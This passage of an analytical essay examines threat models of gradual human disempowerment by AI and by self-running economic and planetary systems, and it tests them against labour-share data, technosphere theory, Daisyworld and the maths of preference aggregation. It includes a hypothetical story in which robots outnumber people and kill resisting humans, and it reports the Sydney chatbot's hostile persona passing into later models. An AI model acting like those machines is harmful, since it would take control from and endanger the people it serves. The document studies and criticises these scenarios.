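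The company then replaces the inventor, the workers and the chief executive with machines, and each change makes business sense. Next, an automated investment fund buys the shares. Finally the mother disappears too, and the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials to other companies of the same kind. If this happened everywhere, the economy could keep growing for centuries without benefiting anyone.

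The last step is the hardest to believe, because somebody has to buy the product. Alexander's answer is a closed loop in which one company turns steel into mining robots and another uses mining robots to produce steel. If each accepts the other's product as payment, they could keep expanding whether or not any person wanted steel. He wasn't sure a whole economy could work this way, because the first companies had to sell to people, and later ones had to sell to people or to companies that sold to people. Nobody would pay to set up a loop that served no one, so one would have to form by accident.

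He found it easier to imagine a slow drift through long supply chains. If a hundred layers of companies separate a mine from the people it serves, and the companies in each layer slightly misjudge what the next layer needs, the mine could end up doing something very odd. His example was a proposal to build floating platforms halfway between New York and London so that traders could gain a fraction of a second. Small errors in different directions would partly cancel out, so the drift would be most serious if most errors went in the same direction, for instance towards whatever is easiest to measure.

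A reader named Graeme objected in the post's comments that the owners of the first AIs would still be around. Even if nearly everybody else became economically useless, a few million extremely rich people would go on wanting things. That would be a disaster for most of humanity, but the economy would still serve those owners, who could change its course if they chose.

Alexander did not expect the ascended economy to happen. He thought a superintelligence would probably emerge in a laboratory before anyone had time to build an economy around machines.

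### Deaths that nobody intended

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies the ways AI could lead to the killing of all or almost all humans by who, if anyone, intended it. Four categories are for killing intended by states, other institutions, a few individuals or an AI. The fifth, unintentional omnicide, is for killing that no one intended. The categories cover every case by construction, so the taxonomy gives no evidence of how likely any of them is. It also leaves out extinction through falling birth rates.

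In their story of unintentional omnicide, businesses hand their correspondence to language models, and customers come to prefer the models to human staff. Household robots follow, and many owners think of them as friends. Campaigners argue that the robots are slaves, and more and more places give some of them the same legal rights as people. Some countries let AI systems run for office. By 2030, robots do nearly all paid work and outnumber people as consumers and voters.

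Farming then becomes less profitable than covering the land with solar panels. Pollution that is harmless to machines also increases in some regions. People protest, but they have little money and few votes, and most starve within a few years.

This route to disaster is more political than the Production Web, and nobody has to evade a regulator. People give robots rights for humane reasons, but humans are then a minority and can't win a vote to protect the farms. The story needs to explain how people lose or sell the land that feeds them, but it offers little explanation beyond their poverty.

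The label "unintentional" also needs some defence. When a few people turn to violence to regain control, the machines kill them as pests. Under Critch and Tsimerman's rule, if someone means to kill only some people and almost everyone dies as a result, the whole event counts as intentional. They presumably classify this story as unintentional because most of the victims starve for a different reason, but the killings still end one of the last attempts to change course. The story also has many agents who vote, buy land and shoot, although none of them aims at human extinction.

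### Why institutions have served people so far

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose their power even if every AI system did what its users asked. Their argument has six steps:

1. Markets, governments and other large institutions broadly give people what they want, but nothing about them guarantees it.
2. People keep institutions that way deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and also simply because the institutions need their labour and thought.
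3. If institutions come to need people less, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where institutions already reward results that are bad for people, AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Institutions affect one another, so trouble in one can make others worse.
6. If enough of them drift away from human interests together, people could permanently lose the ability to command resources or affect what happens, and perhaps even to feed themselves.

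The argument depends mostly on its second and third steps. For the economy, they amount to Alexander's argument about the coffee-picking robot, which is that companies serve customers who can pay, and most customers can pay only because some company employs them.

Earlier machines didn't break this circle because they left people something else to do. A calculator does arithmetic, but someone has to know which sum to work out. AI may do both, and employers would have reasons to let it. They can copy a trained AI system for the price of the computing power, whereas a person takes years to train. They also pay social security contributions for workers and follow safety rules that have few equivalents for software. People who expect machines to take over an occupation may stop training for it, and the shortage would then give employers another reason to buy the machines.

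Losing influence wouldn't necessarily make people poor. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. In the relative form, people live well on dividends or state payments but no longer steer the economy. In the absolute form, machines outbid people for land and energy until they struggle to afford necessities. Only the absolute form could kill most people, though Kulveit and colleagues count a permanent loss of control as a catastrophe in itself.

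Governments have needed people too, as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that this need was a key reason states became more responsive to their citizens. Even a dictator has to keep his security forces reasonably content, and their members can refuse to fire on a crowd. A dictator who used autonomous weapons instead might not face such refusals.

Rentier states, which live on revenue from oil or another resource instead of taxing their people's work, are the nearest thing to a test of this view. They tend to be less accountable to their citizens, because they don't need taxes from them and can use the resource revenue to buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. This is fairly good evidence that a government is more accountable to its people when it depends on them. It is much weaker evidence for absolute disempowerment, since several of the richest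 oil states spend lavishly on their citizens. Norway was also a democracy before it found oil and has stayed one, so institutions built while a government depends on its people may survive after that dependence ends.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that selection has limited the damage culture can do. Some ideas spread from person to person even though they harm the people who hold them, but an idea that ruins a community tends to disappear along with it. If machines can write, pass on and choose between ideas, that limit no longer applies.

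Their early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and this material entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting then brought out similar behaviour in another company's model. Sydney shows that a pattern of behaviour can pass from one AI system to another through published text. However, people did most of the spreading because they found the character fascinating, and AI companies now usually adjust their public models to keep it from appearing.

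### How pressure on one institution spreads to others

Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons not to rely on institutions to keep each other in line. The state might do this, for example, by taxing companies and sharing out the money if AI impoverishes workers.

The influence that lets one institution correct another can also do harm. Tobacco companies used their profits for decades to sway legislators and public attitudes. Similarly, a company that makes money by replacing workers can spend some of it on lobbying and advertising for looser rules, which let it replace more workers and give it more money to spend on influence.

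A remedy may also move the problem elsewhere. If people live on payments from a state that taxes AI companies, their incomes are protected, but the government gains power over them. It also loses one of its main reasons to listen to them, because it no longer depends on their taxes. Letting the state control AI's effect on culture has a similar drawback, since it gives officials more say over what voters read and hear.

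Finally, the same incentives affect all the institutions at once, and no one has to coordinate the responses. AI companies already oppose some regulation to protect future profits, governments compete to develop AI for economic and strategic reasons, and some people who have intense relationships with chatbots try to reduce the stigma around them.

How much influence people lose depends on how strongly the pressures reinforce each other. Suppose people lose 1 percent of their influence over the economy, and the resulting changes in politics and culture reduce it by another half a percent, then a quarter, and so on. The total loss approaches 2 percent. If each round instead reduces their influence by as much as the one before, the loss keeps growing until something outside the loop stops it. The argument for catastrophe depends on this stronger feedback or a very large initial loss. The tobacco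 companies used money to gain influence, but that influence had limits. Governments eventually taxed cigarettes heavily and restricted their advertising, and smoking fell in many countries.

### What the figures on income show

The economic part of the argument starts from Kulveit and colleagues' claim that pay for labour has stayed at around 60 percent of US GDP for over a century, and that consumer spending is fairly stable at around 70 percent. They take this to mean that the economy still consists mainly of people producing things for other people. If machines were displacing people, labour's share should fall.

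Labour's share of US output has fallen. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put it at 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) gave 53.0 percent for the third quarter and also called that the lowest, which implies that the Bureau had revised the second-quarter figure upwards. Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026) reported a separate Commerce Department measure, which put workers' pay and benefits at 49.6 percent of national income in the third quarter. On that measure, 2026 is on track to be the first year below half since 1929.

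Neither number belongs next to the 60 percent in *Gradual Disempowerment*, because the measures cover different things.

| Measure | What it covers | Earlier value | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure in *Gradual Disempowerment* | Pay for labour as a share of GDP | about 60% | – |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | Nonfarm businesses, which produce about 76% of GDP | 63.9% (early 2000) | 53.0% |
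| Commerce Department | Employees' pay and benefits as a share of all domestic income | about 58% (1970) | 49.6% |

The Bureau leaves out government, nonprofit institutions and households. It includes the self-employed by assuming that they earn as much per hour as employees in the same sector. The Commerce Department's figure covers the whole economy but counts only employees' earnings as pay. Much of the gap between 60 percent and 49.6 percent comes from these different definitions rather than from a fall in labour's share since the paper came out.

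Comparing one series with itself over time is safer, and it casts doubt on the claim of stability. The Bureau's figure averaged 62.4 percent in the 1980s, according to Scheid (2026), and Popular Information's *a new low for american workers* (2026) gives 63.9 percent for the first quarter of 2000. By early 2025 it had fallen to 55.3 percent. Nearly four-fifths of the fall since 2000 had happened by then, before AI could do much office work unaided. Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026) attributes the long decline to weaker unions and the movement of factory jobs abroad, and mentions AI only as a possible recent cause.

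Labour's share has fallen faster lately, losing about 2.3 points between early 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, more than four times its average rate of decline over the previous 25 years. The details for the second quarter of 2026 point to rising prices rather than AI. Labour's share is the labour cost of a unit of output divided by its price. In the business sector, the Bureau of Labor Statistics found labour costs per unit rising at an annual rate of 1.2 percent and prices rising at 7.4 percent. That difference would take about 0.8 points off labour's share in a single quarter, close to the whole fall that the Bureau reported. People also worked slightly more hours than before.

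In that quarter, then, prices rose faster than pay, and businesses used at least as much human labour as before. AI may still have contributed, for instance by making workers more nervous about asking for a raise. The figures can't rule that out, but they don't show machines replacing people in production.

Consumer spending has held up better. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Personal Consumption Expenditures* (2026), it grew by 4.6 percent in dollar terms between the third quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. The dollar value of business output grew by about 4.9 percent over the same period, based on the Bureau of Labor Statistics' indexes. If the rest of the economy grew at a similar rate, consumers' share of GDP barely changed. Households can evidently keep up their spending for a while as labour's share falls, by drawing on dividends, pensions, benefits or loans.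 This is mildly reassuring about the economy as a whole, but we can't tell from the total how much of the spending comes from a rich minority.

Consumer spending is also a poor measure of people's power. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic product* (2025), it rose from 74 percent of GDP in 1929 to almost 82 percent in 1932, when the Depression had wiped out much of business investment and millions were out of work. By 1942 it had fallen to about 53 percent because the government had switched factories to making weapons, even though workers were scarce and the state needed them badly.

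A fall in either share would therefore mean little on its own. If hours and hourly pay both fell for years while output kept growing, that would be much better evidence that employers no longer needed people. If households' share of spending then shrank in peacetime, as companies produced more for each other's machines, the economy would start to resemble the one Alexander imagined. It would still matter who owned the companies. Kulveit and colleagues want statisticians to measure AI's share of GDP separately from labour's and capital's, and to track how many major corporate decisions AI systems make.

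Healthy wages wouldn't refute the argument either. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model in which machines take over a growing fraction of tasks. Wages rise at first and collapse only shortly before the machines can do everything. If the real economy behaved this way, workers would be doing well for most of the time they still had the bargaining power to protect themselves.

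## The view that the economy, technology and the biosphere act as one planetary system

Some Earth scientists and ecological economists think people lost control of their institutions long before machines could do office work. They attribute this to the size of the system that formed as billions of people came to depend on the same connected farms, power grids, banks and ministries, which they think is now too large for anyone inside it to control its direction.

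Peter Haff, a professor of geology and engineering at Duke University, calls this system the technosphere. He considers it a layer of the planet, like the atmosphere, the oceans, the rocks and living matter. It includes machines, roads and cities, but also governments, schools, farm animals and most of the world's people. Haff counts people as parts of it partly because so few could live without it. Mendes (2021), in *Does the Sustainability of the Anthropocene Technosphere Imply an Existential Risk*, cites Haff's estimate that without the technosphere the population would fall from almost 8 billion to about 10 million, close to its Stone Age level.

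### Haff's six rules

Haff (2014), in *Humans and technology in the Anthropocene*, sums up the position of people in the technosphere in six rules:

1. Inaccessibility: large parts of the technosphere can't act directly on the people in them. A tax office has to send a letter or an inspector.
2. Impotence: most people can't noticeably change how a large technological system behaves. Governments rarely drop a policy because somebody complains.
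3. Control: nobody can control a technological system that can behave in more ways than they can.
4. Reciprocity: people can deal directly only with things of about their own size, such as a phone, but not with a microchip or the whole phone network.
5. Performance: most people have to do some work that keeps the technosphere running.
6. Provision: the technosphere has to give most people conditions in which they can survive and work.

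The rule of control is the strongest support for the claim that the technosphere runs itself. It draws on the work of W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics, who showed that a regulator needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it has to counter. If a greenhouse can get too hot, too cold or too dry, a gardener with only a heater and a vent can't keep the plants healthy. But a regulator needs to match only the disturbances that affect what it is trying to control. The air in a heated room can move in countless ways, but a thermostat with two settings can still control its temperature. Likewise, an inspector can fine polluters without predicting what else they will do. Ashby's principle is a good reason to think nobody can direct the whole technosphere, but a government might still control one thing in it, such as the use of a dangerous chemical.

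The rules of performance and provision form a loop in which people work to get the goods and services they want, their work expands the technosphere, and the technosphere supplies more goods. The loop protects people only while the technosphere depends on their work. Mendes quotes Haff's remark that, to the technosphere, people who are too sick to work or have no home are "broken parts", which it discards unless someone can repair them. That is a poor description of rich countries, which spend about 8 percent of GDP on public pensions, mostly for people who will never work again.

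Donges, Lucht and colleagues (2017), in *The technosphere in Earth system analysis*, object that Haff ignores people's ability to think about their situation and change it together. States and other large organisations can sometimes redirect an energy system, even though one person can't. They add that if Haff were right, efforts at sustainable development would be futile. Haff (2023), in *Technosphere*, replies that physical limits determine which aims people can achieve, and he is right that a conclusion can be true even if it is unwelcome.

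Two examples from Donges and colleagues make a better case against Haff. Governments banned CFCs, the gases that were destroying the ozone layer, and Germany gave up nuclear power. Haff could answer that these changes only replaced parts of the technosphere, since refrigerators now run on other gases and Germans still use plenty of electricity. But replacing CFCs was enough to protect the ozone layer. If people can replace whichever part does the damage, it matters much less that nobody controls the whole system.

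The technosphere recovers from some disturbances. Technosphere Magazine's *Taking on the Technosphere* points out that when part of the power grid fails, many people and automatic equipment work to restore it. The grid fits Alex Flint's definition of an optimising system because it returns to working order after many kinds of breakdown. However, the people repairing it all want the power back, so their own purposes explain the recovery.

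*Technosphere* goes further, saying that every system has an intrinsic purpose, to ensure its own survival, and that this requires neither consciousness nor intention. But if every system has this purpose, any prediction we draw from it about the technosphere would apply equally to a candle flame.

### The economic superorganism

A more specific proposal is that the technosphere tends towards using more energy. Nate Hagens, who works on energy and the economy, argues in *Economics for the future* (2020) that ordinary decisions to save time and make money add up to an economy that keeps consuming more energy, though nobody has decided that it should. He calls the result a superorganism.

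One of his examples is a dairy farm. Milking a cow by hand takes 120 hours a year. With electric milking machines it takes 27 hours and 1,100 kilowatt-hours of electricity. At 5 cents a kilowatt-hour and $5 an hour for labor, the farmer spends $55 to save 93 hours of work worth $465. Full automation cuts the work to 12 hours and raises the electricity use to 3,000 kilowatt-hours. Most industries have faced a similar choice, and the cheaper option has usually used more energy. By 2018, the world economy was running on a constant 17 trillion watts, more than 80 percent of it from fossil fuels.

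Hagens compares people to starlings. Each bird copies its neighbours, avoids getting too close and flies towards the centre, and tens of thousands of them form a swirling flock that none of them planned. He suggests that most people also follow three simple rules. They cooperate with others to earn a surplus, behave in ways their culture approves of, and spend the surplus on comfort and enjoyment.

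The economists John Gowdy and Lisi Krall trace the superorganism back to farming. Foragers depend on what grows wild, but farmers can grow more food, and their surplus feeds specialists who do other work. In *The ultrasocial origin of the Anthropocene* (2013), Gowdy and Krall argue that from about 8,000 years ago selection between societies shaped them into units for producing surplus. In *The economic origins of ultrasociality* (2015), they compare these societies with those of social insects that also farm and divide their labour. Gowdy's *The Ultrasocial Origin of Our Existential Crisis* (2021) describes the superorganism as an autonomous network of technologies, institutions and beliefs dedicated to producing a surplus.

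The comparison with insects works better for a society than for the world. Ant colonies compete and produce new colonies, so selection can favour traits that help a whole colony. Societies compete too, and farming societies often displaced foraging ones. But there is only one world economy, and it doesn't reproduce, so selection between world economies can't have given it a purpose.

Gowdy and Hagens both sometimes deny that the superorganism has any such purpose. P2P Foundation quotes Gowdy calling it a "self-organizing system with no self" and Hagens denying that human societies have a hive mind. Yet Hagens writes in *Economics for the future* that the superorganism has survival instincts that override those of individual people. His starling example supports only the more modest claim that a group can organise itself without a collective mind.

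The COVID-19 pandemic tested whether energy use recovers after a disruption. According to BP's annual energy reviews, world energy consumption fell by about 4.5 percent in 2020, the largest fall since the Second World War, and by 2021 it was above its 2019 level. People started travelling and buying things again as soon as they could. This is good evidence that the economy tends to return to high energy use after a disruption, although people's wish for comfort and income is enough to explain it.

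Energy use can't keep growing forever. At 2 percent a year it doubles every 35 years, and starting from 17 trillion watts it would match all the sunlight the Earth absorbs in about 450 years. Hagens expects growth to end much sooner, when cheap fuel runs short and lenders stop financing the shortfall. He calculates that a 30 percent fall in US GDP would return income per person to its 1990s level. A fall of that size could be very painful, especially if it was sudden, but American society functioned at that level of income in the 1990s.

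Haff and Hagens disagree about whether people could manage with less energy. Haff thinks that human well-being requires ever more energy, for health care and protection against disasters, and that no planet can supply it indefinitely. He calls this the fundamental dilemma of the Anthropocene, the proposed geological epoch of human dominance. Hagens argues that extra energy adds little to well-being once people have met their basic needs. He reports that Americans use 20 times as much energy per person as Filipinos, but that about the same share of each population say they are very happy.

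The record in rich countries supports Hagens on this point. Energy use per American is about a fifth below its 1979 peak, even though incomes have risen a great deal. The fall is partly due to factories moving abroad. Still, economic growth does not always require the people who benefit from it to use more energy.

Hagens is less persuasive on carbon. He wrote that renewables were adding to fossil fuels instead of replacing them, and in 2018 world electricity demand grew by more than all the world's solar panels could supply. But in the first half of 2025, according to the energy think tank Ember, solar and wind power grew faster than electricity demand, and power stations burned slightly less fossil fuel than a year earlier. This change is recent and covers only electricity. The Global Carbon Project, an international group of climate scientists, projected that total fossil emissions would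 still reach a record 38.1 billion tonnes in 2025. Still, the change in electricity shows how an economy could keep using more energy without burning more carbon, which would remove much of the danger even if nobody ever controlled the superorganism.

### Fourteen traps

A society can also become stuck with a practice that used to help it. *Evolution of the polycrisis* (Søgaard Jørgensen, Jansen and colleagues, 2023) borrows the idea of an evolutionary trap from biology. Seabirds, for example, evolved to eat whatever looks like food at sea, which worked until the sea contained plastic. An Anthropocene trap is a practice that spreads across continents because it works and starts to harm people only later, when it is hard to give up.

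Their main example is antibiotic resistance. Doctors and farmers adopt antibiotics because the drugs save people and animals. Hospitals and farms come to rely on them, and companies develop new drugs as bacteria become resistant to the old ones. Resistance spreads between countries, but poor monitoring hides how far it has spread. Eventually some infections resist every drug, and by then hospitals can't do without antibiotics.

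They identified 14 traps:

| Group | Traps |
|---|---|
| Global | Simplification of farming and other production; growth for its own sake; overshoot of ecological limits; international division; contagion |
| Technology | Infrastructure lock-in; chemical pollution; existential technology, such as nuclear weapons; technological autonomy; misinformation |
| Structural | Short-termism; overconsumption; loss of contact with nature; loss of local social ties |

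Technological autonomy is the trap that involves AI. People may come to rely on automated systems that then stop meeting human needs. In 2023, Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues thought this trap was growing but less advanced than most of the others.

The list came from exercises at the Stockholm Resilience Centre, a research institute, between 2020 and 2022. Twenty-eight staff members answered a questionnaire and named 61 processes that shape the modern world. After a series of seminars, ten of the paper's authors proposed traps, which were sorted into a final list at two workshops. To qualify, a trap had to begin as something useful, cause or threaten harm on a global scale, and have a mechanism that makes it hard to escape. Three authors then rated each trap, using published data and their own judgement. They concluded that 12 of the 14 might have reached the stage at which escape becomes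 difficult, although four of those might still be at the stage before.

They also judged how each of the 14 traps affects the other 13, a total of 182 effects. They rated 83 of these (about 45 percent) as reinforcing, 6 (3 percent) as dampening, and the rest as neutral or uncertain. (The paper gives the total of reinforcing and dampening effects as 87, though the two counts add to 89.) International division, short-termism, overconsumption and technological autonomy each reinforce eight other traps. For example, a government that thinks only about the next few years is more likely to keep its coal-fired power stations running.

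The lopsided result is weaker evidence about the world than it seems. The researchers were looking for harmful processes that are hard to stop, so they left out anything that mainly stabilises societies, such as public health services or trade between former enemies. They also rated only the direction of each effect, not its size. Size matters because 83 weak effects could fade away where a few strong ones would grow.

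Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues call their assessment a first step and invite others to scrutinise it. They are more hopeful than Haff. The Beijer Institute (2024) quotes Peter Søgaard Jørgensen saying that people can break out of dead ends if they nurture their capacity to act together. Jonathan Donges, who was lead author on the 2017 critique of Haff, also co-wrote the assessment.

Flint's definition of an optimising system requires a small set of end states, but neither the superorganism's growing energy use nor the spread of drug resistance reaches one. Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues suggest describing many traps as paths that a system returns to, instead of fixed points. By that looser standard, economic growth and the race between new drugs and resistant bacteria qualify as optimising systems if they resume after an interruption. A list of 14 traps that make each other worse doesn't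 qualify as one system, because nobody has shown that the traps would move back towards a common outcome if a government fixed one of them.

### Daisyworld

In the 1970s, the chemist James Lovelock and the biologist Lynn Margulis proposed that living things help keep the Earth fit for life. They called the combined system of life and its surroundings Gaia. Critics asked how bacteria and plants could keep a planet habitable without planning to. In 1983, Andrew Watson and Lovelock answered with a mathematical model called Daisyworld.

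Daisyworld is a planet with only black daisies, white daisies and bare ground, under a sun that slowly brightens. White daisies reflect 75 percent of the sunlight, bare ground 50 percent and black daisies 25 percent. A patch of black daisies is therefore 5°C warmer than bare ground, and a patch of white ones is 5°C cooler. Both kinds grow best at 22.5°C and can't grow below 5°C or above 40°C. At a temperature T in between, their growth rate is

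β = 1 − 0.003265 × (22.5 − T)²

New daisies need empty ground, so each kind spreads at the rate xβ, where x is the bare fraction of the planet. Each kind dies at a rate of 0.3, so its area is steady when xβ = 0.3.

If both kinds of daisy are present and steady, they must have the same growth rate β. The black patches are 10°C warmer than the white ones, so their growth rates match only if the two temperatures are equally far from 22.5°C, with the white patches at 17.5°C and the black ones at 27.5°C. At those temperatures β is about 0.92, so x is about 0.33. Daisies therefore cover about two-thirds of the planet while both kinds persist, and a change in the sun's brightness changes only the mixture of colours.

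Now suppose the sun brightens a little. Both kinds of patch warm up, which brings the white daisies closer to their best temperature and takes the black ones further from theirs. White daisies spread and black ones retreat, so the planet reflects more sunlight and cools until the patches are back at 17.5°C and 27.5°C. With Watson and Lovelock's constants, the temperatures work out as follows:

| Sunlight (1 = standard) | Black daisies | White daisies | Temperature with daisies | Temperature without daisies |
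|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | 67% | almost none | 26°C | 5°C |
| 1.00 | 27% | 40% | 22°C | 27°C |
| 1.36 | almost none | 67% | 19°C | 51°C |

As the sunlight nearly doubles, a bare planet warms by about 46°C, while the planet with daisies cools by about 7°C. The difference arises because each kind of daisy grows faster or slower depending on the temperature of its own patch, without any daisy aiming to control the planet's temperature.

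Daisyworld is an optimising system by Flint's definition, with a narrow range of temperatures as its target. After the black daisies have gone, the white ones can keep the planet fairly cool only until sunlight reaches about 1.56. Then they die out and the temperature jumps from about 31°C to 62°C. Dimming the sun slightly doesn't bring them back, because the bare ground is now far too hot for them. Sunlight has to fall to about 1.22 before a few white daisies can start to spread again.

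The daisies stabilise the planet only because of the temperatures at which they happen to grow best. If white daisies grew best in the cold and black ones in the heat, a warm spell would help the black ones spread, and they would warm the planet further. The model shows that life can regulate a planet without a plan, but it gives no reason to expect that life usually will.

### Whether planets can evolve

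The biologists W. Ford Doolittle, in 1981, and Richard Dawkins, in *The Extended Phenotype* (1982), had already asked why real organisms would have traits that happen to stabilise the planet. Mammals keep a steady body temperature because ancestors that did it well left more offspring. The Earth has no parents, offspring or competitors, so natural selection can't have improved its temperature regulation in the same way. Dawkins added that if a plant used some of its resources to produce oxygen for the good of the planet, plants that didn't would outbreed it.

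The objection about cheats doesn't apply to Daisyworld, because a daisy's colour benefits the daisy itself before it cools or warms the planet. Daisyworld doesn't resolve the objection about competing planets.

Doolittle later became more sympathetic to Gaia. In "Natural Selection through Survival Alone, and the Possibility of Gaia" (2014), he argued that selection can work on things that never reproduce, provided some last longer than others. Suppose there are 1,000 planets with life. On 500 of them, life has a 10 percent chance of dying out in each 100 million years. On the other 500, feedbacks keep the climate steadier and the chance is 1 percent. After 3 billion years, life survives on about 21 of the planets without these feedbacks and 370 of the planets with them. Nearly all the living planets now have stabilising feedbacks, although no planet has produced another. A planet that lasts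 also has more time to acquire further stabilising features.

Selection by survival is much weaker than ordinary natural selection, because a planet that does well can't make copies of itself for evolution to improve. It is also hard to test with only one planet, because people could only have evolved on a planet where life had lasted, whether through helpful feedbacks or luck.

Toby Tyrrell, an Earth scientist at the University of Southampton, tried to separate the effects of chance and climate feedbacks in a 2020 study. He simulated 100,000 planets with randomly chosen feedbacks and ran each one 100 times with different random shocks. About 8,700 planets stayed habitable for 3 billion years in at least one run, but roughly 4,500 of those did so in fewer than 10. Feedbacks clearly helped, since some planets stayed habitable far more often than others. But survival also often depended on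 chance, so the Earth's long record of life is weak evidence that it would recover from a new kind of shock.

### How life has changed its own conditions

Cyanobacteria, the first organisms to split water with sunlight, released oxygen as waste. For a long time, iron in the sea and volcanic gases absorbed the oxygen. Around 2.4 billion years ago, in what geologists call the Great Oxidation, oxygen began to build up in the air from less than a hundred-thousandth of its present level.

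Oxygen was poisonous to many of the microbes then alive. It also destroyed methane, a greenhouse gas that may have been keeping the planet warm, so it may have helped cause severe ice ages. Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues describe the event as a mass extinction of organisms that lived without oxygen. That is plausible, but microbes leave too few fossils to measure how many died. Some of the survivors' descendants live in mud and in animals' guts. Much later, oxygen made large animals possible.

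In 2006, Colin Goldblatt, Timothy Lenton and Watson suggested why the air didn't lose its oxygen again. Once there was enough oxygen to form an ozone layer, the ozone blocked much of the ultraviolet light that had been helping methane use up oxygen. In their model, the air can settle at either a very low or a much higher level of oxygen. Each level would meet Flint's definition, because the air returns to it after a small disturbance. But nothing was improving conditions for the cyanobacteria or any other organism. The cyanobacteria kept releasing oxygen as waste until the air shifted from the low level to the higher one.

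People are now changing the air much faster. Plants and oceans absorb about half of the carbon dioxide that people emit, and some of this is a stabilising feedback, since extra carbon dioxide helps many plants to grow. But warming leaves more carbon dioxide in the air, because it dries out forests, makes fires more likely and reduces how much of the gas seawater can hold. In November 2025, the Global Carbon Project estimated that the effect of climate change on land and oceans accounted for about 8 percent of the rise in atmospheric carbon dioxide since 1960. The World Meteorological Organization reported that the concentration rose by 3.5 parts per million between 2023 and 2024, the largest annual increase since modern measurements began in 1957, and said that fires and weaker absorption by land and sea had probably contributed.

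This feedback makes warming worse, but at its present strength it can't cause runaway warming. If the feedback causes 8 of every 100 units of the rise, then 92 units of direct increase produce 100 in total. The feedback could be stronger on a hotter planet, so the past figure may not hold over the next century.

The feedback amplifies any change rather than returning carbon dioxide to a particular level, so it is not an optimising system either. In most climate models, the global temperature stays roughly level for decades after people stop emitting carbon dioxide altogether. The sustained push towards warming comes from an economy in which burning fuel is still profitable.

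## The objection that such systems have no single objective and are not agents

Nate Hagens says the world economy has survival instincts, and financial reporters often write that the markets want lower interest rates. Taken literally, both statements assume that a huge number of people can want something as a group. This can be false even when each person knows exactly what they want.

The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, found the simplest case. Suppose three councillors have money for a clinic, a bridge or a school, and rank them like this:

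| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Clinic | Bridge | School |
| Ben | Bridge | School | Clinic |
| Chloe | School | Clinic | Bridge |

Ana and Chloe prefer the clinic to the bridge, Ana and Ben prefer the bridge to the school, and Ben and Chloe prefer the school to the clinic. Each councillor's preferences are consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle.

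A council like this will pay to end up where it started. Say it has plans for a school, and a builder offers to swap them for plans for a bridge if the council adds $100. The builder then offers to swap the bridge plans for clinic plans for another $100, and the clinic plans for the school plans for a third $100. A majority accepts each offer, so the council has its school plans back and is $300 poorer. The chair can also pick the winner by choosing the order of the votes. If the bridge and the school go first, the bridge wins and then loses to the clinic. That result depends on the chair's agenda, so it would be misleading to report that the council wanted a clinic.

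Such cycles seem to be rare in real elections, but no voting rule fully avoids the problem. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that any rule that always turns people's rankings of three or more options into a consistent group ranking must have another serious fault. It might let one voter dictate the result, override a unanimous preference, or let the group's choice between two options depend on what voters think of a third.

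### Why a market need not behave like one buyer

Markets may have the same problem, even though they don't hold votes. Many economic models treat all the consumers in a country as one "representative" consumer with consistent tastes. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, argues that this has no plausible justification. His main evidence is a set of results that Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved in the 1970s.

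Their theorem concerns people who bring goods to a market and trade them at the posted prices. Each person has textbook preferences, which means they prefer more to less and mixtures to extremes, and their choices are consistent. At any set of prices, each person wants to end up with certain amounts of each good. Their excess demand is those amounts minus what they brought, and the market's excess demand is the sum of everyone's.

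Three features of individual demand still hold when the demands of many people are added together. A small change in prices causes only a small change in what people want. The goods people want to acquire are worth exactly as much as the goods they want to give up. Doubling every price leaves demand unchanged, because only relative prices matter. Debreu showed that no other feature is certain to hold. Any pattern of excess demand with these three features could be produced by some group of textbook consumers, at least as long as no price gets too close to zero. The group needs no more consumers than there are goods.

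A small village shows how much can go wrong. It has equal numbers of fishers and farmers. Each week every fisher brings 35 fish to market and every farmer brings 35 loaves. Fishers always eat three fish with each loaf, and farmers always eat three loaves with each fish. For each pair of one fisher and one farmer, the amounts they want are:

| Prices | Fisher wants | Farmer wants | Together they want |
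|---|---|---|---|
| Fish $1, loaf $2 | 21 fish, 7 loaves | 10 fish, 30 loaves | 31 fish, 37 loaves |
| Fish $2, loaf $1 | 30 fish, 10 loaves | 7 fish, 21 loaves | 37 fish, 31 loaves |

When bread is expensive, the pair choose the basket with more bread for $105, although they could have had the other for $99. When fish is expensive, they choose the basket with more fish, although the one with more bread would again have cost $6 less. A single shopper who did this would be contradicting herself, because each time she would be rejecting a cheaper basket that she chooses when it costs more. Yet no villager's tastes change. The pair's choice reverses because the farmers like bread and are richer when it is expensive.

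If fish and loaves cost the same, the villagers want exactly the 35 of each that are on sale. But this balance is unstable, like the pencil standing on its point. Once bread becomes slightly more expensive, people want more loaves than there are, so sellers raise the price again. The shortage persists at every higher price, and the fishers get poorer until their fish are worth nothing and they can't buy bread. If fish become slightly more expensive instead, the farmers are ruined. So the market doesn't return to its balance after a disturbance, which an optimising system in Alex Flint's sense would have to do.

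The village is contrived, and the price would settle if people were more willing to switch from bread to fish when bread became more expensive. The theorem shows what could happen in some economy, but not how often it does. Some economists concluded from it that the theory of markets predicts nothing at all. Chiappori and Ekeland (2011) call this conclusion somewhat excessive in *New Developments in Aggregation Economics*. An economist who also knows what each person owns can rule out some combinations of prices and purchases.

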